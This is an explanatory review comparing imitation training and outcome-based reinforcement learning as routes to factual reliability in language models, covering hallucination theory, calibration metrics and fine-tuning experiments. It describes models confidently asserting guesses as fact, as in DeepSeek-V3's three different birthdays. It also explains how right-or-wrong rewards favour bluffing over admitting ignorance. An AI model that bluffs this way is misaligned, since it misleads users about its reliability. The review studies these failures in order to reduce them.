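# Learning from consequences versus imitating text as a route to reliable factuality

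## What are the two ways of training, and how is factual reliability measured?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. They answer factual questions fluently, but some of their answers are false. A false answer does the most harm when it sounds as confident as a true one, because the reader then has no cue to check it. Researchers usually call such answers hallucinations, but *confident error* is a more exact term. It means a false statement made with no sign of doubt, or with a stated confidence well above the chance that it is true.

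Developers can train a model to imitate existing text, or they can let it write its own answers and reward those that pass a check outside the text, such as a reference answer, a software test or a later event. The second method is appealing because it provides feedback on whether an answer was right, which a weather forecaster gets by finding out each evening whether it rained but not by copying old forecasts. Whether such feedback also helps language models get facts right has to be tested by experiment, and understanding the experiments requires some vocabulary.

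### From raw text to a chatbot

Training starts with pretraining. Software splits a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every step of such a process for a family of open models in *Olmo 3*. The models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion more to teach them to handle long documents. Nothing in the training text marks a sentence as true or false, which is central to the explanation of hallucination in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025).

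After pretraining, a model does little but continue text. Given a question about the capital of France, it may well produce a question about the capital of Germany (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to answer instead. Developers collect prompts with good answers, often around a million of them and now mostly written by other language models, and train the model to give those answers a high probability. The loss function, which training minimizes, is the same as in pretraining. Both stages are therefore *imitation training*, but the model imitates different text in each.

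Reinforcement learning works on the model's own output. The model writes an answer, something scores it, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, set the two objectives side by side. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x, and r(x, y) for the reward:

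- SFT: minimise the average of −log π(y | x), where y comes from a collection of example answers.
- Reinforcement learning: maximise the average of r(x, y), where y comes from the model itself.

A demonstration shows the model one acceptable answer but gives no information about the other answers it was inclined to produce. A reward can also give feedback on those answers, including the false ones if whatever computes the reward can identify them as false.

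So the source of the reward matters a great deal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is rewarded according to that predicted approval. People tend to approve of true answers, but a rater who does not look up a date cannot tell the right one from a plausible wrong one. Lambert calls this kind of reward at best a proxy for the real objective.

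*Outcome training* is reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on a check of the result. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name. RLVR keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a verification function, so the model is rewarded only when the function confirms the answer. Usually this is a *binary reward*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

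The term "verifiable" covers several kinds of grading. Ettinger and colleagues used a program to compare mathematics answers with a reference, ran tests on code, and wrote functions to detect violations of precise instructions. For general chat, another language model graded the answer between 0 and 1, sometimes without a reference answer, which is closer to RLHF than to a check. Chat supplied 21,387 of the 104,869 prompts in this stage for their reasoning models. The nearest thing to a test of factual knowledge seems to have been a set of 7,129 college-level exam questions among those chat prompts. A model can therefore go through a long course of outcome training without its reward ever depending on most of the claims about people, dates and places that its users will ask for.

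Real models also combine the two methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model in four stages. It fine-tuned on more than 100,000 samples from an earlier reinforcement learning run, applied RLVR on a large scale, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 samples (most of them the model's own filtered output), and finished with a mix of verifiable and preference rewards. By 2026, according to Lambert, several developers train separate specialist models with both methods and then merge their skills into one model. Comparing two finished models therefore reveals little about either training signal, so it is more informative to compare versions of one model that differ in a single stage.

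### Right, wrong and unanswered

The simplest way to measure factual reliability is to ask a model short questions and sort its replies. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a widely used set of 4,326 questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010, that each have one indisputable answer. A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Declining to answer, such as by saying "I don't know", is called *abstention*.

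Suppose two models are asked the same ten questions. Model A answers all ten and gets four right. Model B gets four right and one wrong, and declines to answer the other five.

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions | 40% | 40% |
| Error rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 60% | 10% |
| Abstention rate | unanswered ÷ all questions | 0% | 50% |
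| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | wrong ÷ (all questions − correct) | 100% | 17% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | correct ÷ answered | 40% | 80% |

Two models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates if one abstains more often. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA. o4-mini had 24% accuracy and a 75% error rate, while gpt-5-thinking-mini had 22% accuracy and a 26% error rate, because o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 52%.

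The measure in the fourth row of the table is often called the "hallucination rate", but papers define that term differently. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 difficult questions, uses the definition in that row, except that it also includes partially correct answers in the denominator. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about named entities, defines the rate as a share of all questions. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both score 38.80% accuracy on *KGHaluBench*, with hallucination rates of 30.00% and 58.67%. Under the *AA-Omniscience* definition, the same replies would give rates of about 49% and 96%.

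The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it describes only a model's behaviour on questions it cannot answer correctly. In the results of Jackson and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26%, among the better figures of late 2025, and an accuracy of 16%. But 26% of the remaining 84% is about 22% of all questions, so the model gave more wrong answers than right ones. A reader who wants to know whether to trust a given answer needs the last row of the table.

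A low error rate is informative only alongside the model's accuracy, because a model that declines every question makes no errors. Jackson and colleagues also report an index, 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions. They point out that a model that declined everything would score 0 on this index, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

None of these counts distinguishes a confident error from a hesitant one. SimpleQA, for example, grades a wrong answer as incorrect even if the model hedges it.

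### Scoring confidence

A model is *calibrated* when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the claims to which it assigns 80% confidence are true. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas for the usual scores. To illustrate them, suppose a model gets six of ten answers right. It assigned 90% confidence to five answers, of which four were right, and 60% to the other five, of which two were right.

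*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. An ECE of zero means that average confidence matches accuracy in every group. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, a gap of 0.10. It gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 40% right, a gap of 0.20. Its ECE is 0.15.

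The *Brier score* of an answer is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. Four right answers at 90% confidence score 0.01 each, the wrong one at 90% scores 0.81, two right answers at 60% score 0.16 each, and three wrong ones at 60% score 0.36 each. The confident error has by far the worst score. The total is 2.25, and the average over the ten answers is 0.225.

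The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that stating the true probability gives the lowest expected score. If an answer has probability p of being right and the stated probability is q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p.

*AUROC* measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the size of the numbers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. In the example there are 24 such pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, which gives 17/24, or 0.71. Random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

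The scores can disagree. Here are the same ten answers under three habits of stating confidence.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five, 60% on five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% on everything | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 99% on everything | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Low expected calibration error (ECE) alone is weak evidence of reliability. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence scores don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

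### Where confidence can be read

All of this assumes that a model has a confidence to score, which can be measured in at least three ways. The first is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer or, similarly, how often it gives the same answer when asked the same question many times. The second is the model's own statement of confidence, such as "I am 80% sure." The third is whether the model chooses to answer or abstain.

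These measures can give different results for the same model. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times and found that for o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, the frequency of the most common answer roughly matched its accuracy. But when they asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, every model tested, including o1-preview, gave higher percentages than its accuracy justified.

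Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured all three. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-way multiple choice and gave them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Its token probabilities were far too extreme, and the researchers had to flatten them heavily to bring ECE down to 0.046. But the probabilities were excellent at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.90. Stated confidence separated right from wrong less well, but it helped predict when a model would abstain, even after controlling for token probability.

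GPT-4o chose poorly which questions to decline. When it had to answer, it got 63.7% right. When the researchers added a fifth option for declining and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though every question had one, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong and declined 56.6%. It lost about 34 correct answers per hundred questions to avoid 23 wrong ones, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only to 69.1%. A rule for declining based on token probabilities would probably have done much better.

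In another model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues found a direction in the internal activity that separates high-confidence cases from low-confidence ones, and shifted the activity along it. Abstention fell from 66.5% at one extreme to 7.0% at the other, while accuracy on attempted questions moved only from 59.2% to 53.7%. A model's readiness to answer can therefore change greatly with little change in how often its answers are right. Training can have a similar effect by accident, since a reward based only on the final answer doesn't directly train the confidence stated with it. After Damani and colleagues trained a model with RLVR, its token probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.72), but its stated confidence did no better than chance (0.50).

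### Fixed or relocated

To test whether outcome training fixes confident error or relocates it, researchers can count a model's confident falsehoods before and after the training, both on tasks like those the reward checked and on tasks it never covered. Confident error is *fixed* if it falls on both kinds of task. It is *relocated* if it falls on the checked kind but persists or grows on the other. "Relocated" is a slightly loose term for errors that merely persist, but a fall confined to the checked tasks should not count as a cure just because it lowers the average. Accuracy must be reported too, because otherwise a model could pass by refusing to answer.

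Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a binary reward on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a data set whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other data sets, accuracy hardly changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In both settings, the ECE after training nearly equals the share of wrong answers, which implies that the model's stated confidence was close to 100% on nearly every answer, compared with an average of about 93% before training. Calibration improved on HotpotQA because more answers were right, even though the model's confidence in its wrong answers rose.

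## Why does imitating text produce confident falsehoods?

A *base model* is a model that has only been through pretraining. Some of its false statements come from false sentences in its training text, but it would make things up even if every sentence in that text were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of OpenAI's 2025 paper. Their proof links writing true statements to the easier task of telling true statements from false ones.

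### From misjudging statements to making them up

Every plausible text a model might write belongs either to a set V of valid texts or to a set E of errors. An admission such as "I don't know her birthday" counts as valid. Training text comes from a probability distribution p that never produces errors. The model is another distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in E.

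The *Is-It-Valid* problem is a sorting task. Half of the test items come from p, and the other half are errors picked at random from E, each with the same chance. Any language model can do the sorting: accept a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and reject it otherwise. Write err_iiv for the share of items that this rule gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that

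err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the gap between how often the model writes texts that the rule accepts and how often such texts occur in p.

The proof treats accepted and rejected texts separately. If the rule accepts a falsehood, the model gives that falsehood a probability above 1/|E|, but the falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

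Let B be the set of rejected texts. The training distribution gives B a probability p(B), all of it on valid texts, so rejecting them adds p(B)/2 to err_iiv. The model must give B at least p(B) − δ. At most |V|/|E| of that can go to valid texts, because B contains at most |V| of them and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|. The remainder, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, goes to falsehoods. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

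Suppose the texts concern the birthdays of ten people, who come up equally often. The possible responses for each person are 365 dates and one admission of ignorance, so |V| is 20 and |E| is 3,640. The training sample happens to include only eight of the birthdays. The model memorises those eight and spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates for each of the other two people.

Each of those dates has a probability of 1/3,650, just under the threshold, so the rule rejects them all, including the two true ones. The two true dates make up 20% of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The model and the training distribution both assign 80% probability to accepted texts, so δ is zero. The bound is 20% minus about 0.5%, or about 19.5%, and the model's error rate is 19.9%.

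The term err_iiv is large when no pattern separates true from false, as with birthdays, and small when a pattern exists, as with spelling. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when a question has many possible wrong answers, but not when the question is yes-or-no, in which case this version of the bound gives little information.

Pretraining keeps the remaining term, δ, small. The pretraining loss, called cross-entropy, is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. If we multiply the probability of every accepted text by a factor s and rescale all probabilities so that they still sum to 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s has magnitude δ at s = 1. So if δ is not zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, and training a flexible enough model would make that improvement.

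A model that memorises the eight birthdays and answers "I don't know" about the other two people makes no errors, but its δ is 0.2. It also gives the two true dates a probability of zero, so its loss on the full distribution is infinite. Judged by how well it imitates the text, it is far worse than the model that guesses.

### Facts that appear only once

Nobody has a list of the facts that a training corpus lacks, but we can estimate their share with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The chance that the next item drawn from a source will be new is roughly the fraction of items seen exactly once so far. If 20% of the birthday mentions in a large corpus concern people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in it, then about 20% of further mentions from the same source would concern people whose birthdays are not in the corpus.

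The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* connects this estimate to errors. If a fact is arbitrary and absent from the training data, the finished model is independent of the answer, so one may as well imagine that someone draws the answer after training has ended. No sorting rule can then beat a coin toss on average. This makes err_iiv about half the share of missing facts, and the factor of 2 in the bound restores the whole share. With 99% probability,

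err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the *singleton rate*, the fraction of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the data. |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, and N is the number of training examples. In Kalai and colleagues' example, a base model trained on data in which 20% of birthday facts appear once should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

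The bound is only approximate. The second term lowers it by just half a percentage point for birthdays, but the third lowers it by 12 points with a million examples, and that falls to half a point only with a billion. The supplement also describes a calibrated model whose error rate hardly exceeds the singleton rate. Like the model in the ten-person case, it memorises what it has seen and guesses evenly otherwise.

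*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proved the first version of this result, for a setting without questions or admissions of ignorance. One example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should give "sandwich" a high probability after "tuna", but a model that uses the same probabilities to write such sentences freely will mostly describe lunches that never took place. If half of such sentences occur only once in the training data, about half of the lunches the model describes should be fictional.

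The result also implies that some errors need another explanation. Models seldom get the capitals of countries wrong, as expected for facts repeated many times. References to books and articles are usually repeated too, on web pages, CVs and publication lists, yet fabricated references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

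Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts repeat. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This slower rise is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

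They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. In fine-tuned language models, this cut hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. The data sets were small and artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to web-scale pretraining, but its direction fits the theory.

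### How a calibrated model can assert falsehoods

A calibrated model can state falsehoods flatly because its calibration concerns the probabilities of texts, and a reader sees only one text. In the ten-person case, the model gives each possible date a probability of 1/365 and is right about each with that frequency, so it is perfectly calibrated. But to answer, it has to produce a single date, and it will write "She was born on 3 July" because that is how people write about birthdays. The reader can't tell from that sentence that the model gave the other 364 dates the same probability.

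In an example from OpenAI, DeepSeek-V3, a finished chatbot model, was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Only someone who saw the three replies together would recognise them as guesses.

Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text does not solve the problem. When a question's answer is missing from its training data, the calibrated model in the supplement replies "I don't know" exactly as often as that reply appears in the text. If writers say they don't know 5% of birthdays, the model says the same about 5% of birthdays, whether or not those are the ones missing from its training data.

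OpenAI's researchers nevertheless hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The theorem allows this because such a program has a large δ. Later training can also raise δ. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. However, a large δ is not a defect for a reader, because a model that declines the right questions departs from the statistics of its training text but can still state confidence that matches its accuracy.

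Even for base models, "inevitable" can mean that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all, or that its hallucination rate is close to the share of missing facts. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, separates these two claims. Under weaker assumptions, the error term in Kalai and Vempala's bound grows with the corpus, so the bound is uninformative for a large enough corpus. This gap in one proof doesn't show that more text removes the errors, and *Innovation* gives a stronger result on whether hallucination must occur.

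All these proofs assume training text without falsehoods. Real text repeats popular mistakes, and a model can learn those as readily as facts. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans named these errors "imitative falsehoods", and in 2021 they published TruthfulQA, a test of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The largest models of the time tended to be the least truthful on it. More training data helps a model get a rarely mentioned birthday right, but imitating the text more closely makes it more likely to repeat a popular myth. OpenAI says that training after pretraining has since reduced such errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

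### When the writer knows more than the model

Supervised fine-tuning adds its own problem, because the writer of an example answer may know things the model does not. (Here, a model "knows" something only in the sense that it can produce the right answer when asked.) Goldberg (2023) explained the consequence in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, building on a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI.

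When asked "Where is Benedict located?" before fine-tuning, Google's PaLM 2-S answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas on different attempts, and never the reference answer, Hubbard County. If a developer then fine-tunes the model to answer "Hubbard County", the model may simply memorise this one answer, which does little harm or good. But training is supposed to generalise, and this example encourages a general habit of naming a specific place whether or not the model has any information about it. If the model had known where Benedict was, the same example would have encouraged it to report what it knew. The developer cannot tell from the example which case applies.

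The argument can also be put in terms of probabilities. Let h stand for what the writer knows and the model does not. The closest imitation of the writer that the model can achieve is an average over the possible values of h:

P(answer | question) = Σ_h P(answer | question, h) · P(h | question)

When the model draws an answer from this average, it in effect guesses h and then writes as if it knew h. If it gives Louisiana a 40% chance, it will answer "Louisiana" 40% of the time, in the tone of a writer who looked it up. Training doesn't push the model to add "I'm not sure", because the writer was sure. Imitating a writer who knows less than the model can also teach it to withhold answers it could have given.

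Most example answers now come from other language models, so the mismatch is often between what two models know. Goldberg warned in 2023 that a model trained to copy ChatGPT's answers would learn to make up answers when only ChatGPT knew the facts, and to decline questions that it could answer but ChatGPT could not. Goldberg concluded that knowledge-seeking questions require reinforcement learning.

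A reader commented under the note that OpenAI's results suggested the opposite. In the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the models trained on demonstrations hallucinated less than the base models, and less than the ones trained further with human feedback. That comparison mostly concerned tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where the human writer and the model have the same facts, so it doesn't show whether the same holds for answers from memory. But the objection was fair in that the mismatch argument, though plausible, had not been tested in a controlled experiment by early 2023.

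### What happens when a model learns unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first measured which facts PaLM 2-S already knew. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples, and collected the most likely answer and 16 random samples per prompt. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as Unknown, as they did for 36% of the questions. They divided the rest into HighlyKnown, MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown according to how reliably the model gave the right answer. Then they fine-tuned the model on data sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

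The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had picked up few of them, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it did worse on the test. A simple formula fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of data that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

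By this formula, accuracy is 44.2% when a model has fully learned a set of known facts and 28.6% when it has fully learned a set of unknown ones. The pattern also held, more weakly, for question types not in the fine-tuning data.

Most of the loss came from facts the model could recall before. It answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly after brief training on Unknown examples alone, but 55.8% after long training on the same examples. Gekhman and colleagues thought the model had probably learned a general behaviour of producing answers regardless of its knowledge, much as Goldberg had argued.

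A replication later cast doubt on that explanation, though not on the effect. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on three small open models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. When the training data contained 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed high.

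To find out why learning new facts makes a model less accurate about old ones, researchers invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes. A million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by as much as 39 points, while a million codes lowered it by no more than 4. The model knew nothing about either kind of place, so if the harm came from a habit of answering without knowledge, both should have done equal damage. With 10,000 facts, the damage rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the model's internal representations of the invented names became more similar to those of real ones. The new facts seem to overwrite old ones stored close by, so that learning about Bergadena disturbs what the model knows about Milan.

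Kaplan and colleagues counted wrong answers to questions the model could once answer, so their results are good evidence about why models forget facts. They don't address Goldberg's main worry, which was whether a model would admit when it had never known the answer.

### A blind guess for unfamiliar questions

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) hypothesized that fine-tuning teaches a model a single *blind guess* for questions it has no information about. The blind guess is the response that would give the lowest average loss over all the unfamiliar training examples if the model had to ignore the question. They predicted that the model would give this response whenever a test question was unfamiliar.

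Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on two sets of multiple-choice questions with options A to D. The correct answers were spread evenly across the four letters in the first set, while the unfamiliar questions in the second had only B or C as answers. Both resulting models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first set moved towards giving all four letters equal probability, and the model trained on the second moved towards splitting the probability equally between B and C.

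The researchers then turned to TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, and trained three models:

- With the true answer as the label for every example, the model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the label for unfamiliar examples, the model said "I don't know" more and more often instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" labels placed at random, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

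So a model needs to see people admit ignorance specifically on the questions that the model itself can't answer.

Reinforcement learning gives a model feedback on its own answers, but it had the same weakness when the reward didn't favor abstaining over guessing. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also earned −3, but learned to abstain when abstaining earned 0. A random guess among four options earns −1.75 on average, so guessing was better than abstaining in the first case and worse in the second.

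### Fitting the examples to the model

These results suggest a defense of imitation. If the problem is a mismatch between what the writer knows and what the model knows, developers can choose examples that match the model's knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues tried this with a data set in which half of the facts were Unknown, changing the label on those facts to "I don't know". They reported the share of questions the model answered and its accuracy on those questions. Together, these figures give the following results over all test questions when training stopped at the best point.

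| Label on unknown examples | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The model gave about 7 fewer correct answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. The gain persisted with longer training, and 61.8% of the model's answers were still correct after 50 passes. Imitation training alone thus greatly reduced confident errors, although the test questions closely resembled the training questions.

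Training only on the facts the model knew best, labelled HighlyKnown, was not ideal either. It gave 40.5% accuracy, against 43.6% for MaybeKnown facts, which the model got right only some of the time. The MaybeKnown examples seem to have helped the model retrieve facts it had stored but did not reliably produce. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 took findings of this kind into account and kept their fine-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

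Developers who want to add new facts can limit the forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues first trained a model briefly on known facts and froze a copy of it. They then trained the model on new facts, with a penalty for moving its output probabilities away from the copy's. The loss on well-known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without this method. On 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, the method reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7. It needs no reward, since the model is trained to imitate the frozen copy as well as the new text.

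Fitting training examples to what a model knows takes a lot of work. Gekhman and colleagues generated more than 15 million answers to classify their data, and the classification applied only to PaLM 2-S. Their "I don't know" labels also blur the line between imitation and learning from consequences. The model learned the labels by imitation, but the researchers chose them by checking the model's own answers against a reference.

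Long answers are harder still. A model asked for a biography may have learned half of the relevant facts. The ideal training example would include only those, so someone would have to write a different example for each model. Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. They trained a reward model on scores from an automated fact-checker to give biographies and plot summaries +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one.

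One reward model was trained on answers written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and another on answers written by Llama 2 7B, the model to be trained. The first greatly overestimated the quality of answers on unfamiliar subjects. Its training data gave high scores to facts it could not recognise as true, so it learned to give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general.

| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
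|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model based on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model based on Llama 2's own answers | 64% | 80% |

Reinforcement learning did better than supervised training, but the comparison did not test imitation at its best, because the supervised model was trained to copy existing biographies and plot summaries full of details it could not have learned beforehand. The comparison between the two reward models is more informative. Both runs used reinforcement learning on the same prompts, but the run whose reward model was trained on another model's answers produced many more false statements.

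## What does a right-or-wrong reward teach a model to do when it is unsure?

The best-known argument for training on consequences comes from a talk John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2023. Schulman thought that reinforcement learning could teach a model when to write "I'm not sure". He accepted that imitation can teach a model to write the phrase, but the people who write the examples don't know what the model knows, so they can't show the model when to use it.

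### The case for consequences

As The Decoder reported the talk, the argument has these steps:

- A trained network holds something like a graph of facts, and fine-tuning teaches it ways of using the graph. If the network already has the fact that *Star Wars* is science fiction, an example question about the film's genre teaches it to report what it has.
- At least for simple questions, the network can also estimate whether it knows the answer, so it could in principle express its uncertainty.
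- Imitation can teach the behaviours this requires, such as voicing doubt, challenging a false premise or admitting a mistake.
- Reinforcement learning can then teach the model when each behaviour is appropriate.

Later experiments support the claim about self-knowledge. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o's token probabilities contain good information about its accuracy, but that the model makes little use of it when deciding whether to decline to answer. Schulman expected reinforcement learning to close this gap. The picture of a fixed graph of facts has held up less well, since Kaplan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on new facts can damage a model's knowledge of old ones. But the argument holds without a fixed graph, as long as the model has some usable information about its own knowledge and the reward makes using it worthwhile.

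Goldberg, who published a written version of the argument the same month, reasoned that made-up answers are usually wrong, so over a long course of training they should score badly, and the model should learn either to rely on what it knows or to abstain. One possible reward would give a very high score to a right answer, a medium-low score to an abstention and a strongly negative score to a wrong answer. By the same logic, a hedged right answer should score lower than an unhedged right one, and a hedged wrong answer should score higher than an unhedged wrong one.

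Goldberg warned that such a reward is hard to get right. The model might learn to say "I don't know" too often, or it might never say it at all, leaving nothing to reinforce. To avoid the second problem, Goldberg suggested teaching the phrase by imitation before reinforcement learning starts.

Schulman doubted the rewards available at the time because OpenAI's reward model didn't measure how much more accurate the preferred answer was, and it favored "what's convincing, what sounds right". Checking against a reference answer removes that second problem, because a wrong date doesn't match the right one however confidently it is stated. In this respect, training on checked outcomes looks like the obvious next step.

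Silver and Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, make a much broader case for learning from consequences in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They contrast *grounded* rewards, which measure what an action did in the world, with human prejudgement, in which an expert scores the action without waiting to see its effects. For example, an expert can judge a health assistant's advice by reading it, while a grounded reward might combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity afterwards.

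Silver and Sutton's main reason is that imitation passes on the errors of its sources. A system trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on answers from 1,000 years ago in terms of gods. People got past those ideas by making predictions and running experiments. They write that an AI system that doesn't test its ideas against reality in a similar way will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Language models show the same problem on a small scale when they repeat popular myths from their training text.

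Their chief example of success is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that a model can learn a great deal from checked outcomes. It is weaker evidence about factual reliability, because the proof checker still rejects bad proofs when someone uses the system, whereas usually nothing checks a chatbot's answer when a user asks for somebody's birthday.

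Much of today's outcome training is only partly grounded, by Silver and Sutton's own standard. They say that training a model to match experts' answers can pass on old mistakes. The reference answer to a question about a birthday also comes from a human record, so if the record is wrong, the model is rewarded for repeating the error.

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton said that large language models have no ground truth because nothing in their training defines the right thing to say. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, "the right thing to do is the thing that gets you reward". Patel objected that a language model does predict the next token and adjusts when it is wrong. Sutton answered that the next token is something for the model to say, not something the world does in response.

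On factual accuracy alone, each side has a point. Pretraining checks every prediction, but only against a text, so if the text gives the wrong birthday, the model scores best by repeating it. However, under Sutton's definition, the right thing to say is whatever earns the reward, which makes bluffing right whenever the reward favours it.

### Why a guess always beats "I don't know"

The usual binary reward favours guessing when a model is unsure. OpenAI proved this for graded tests in a result called Observation 1, and the proof also applies to training with the same kind of score.

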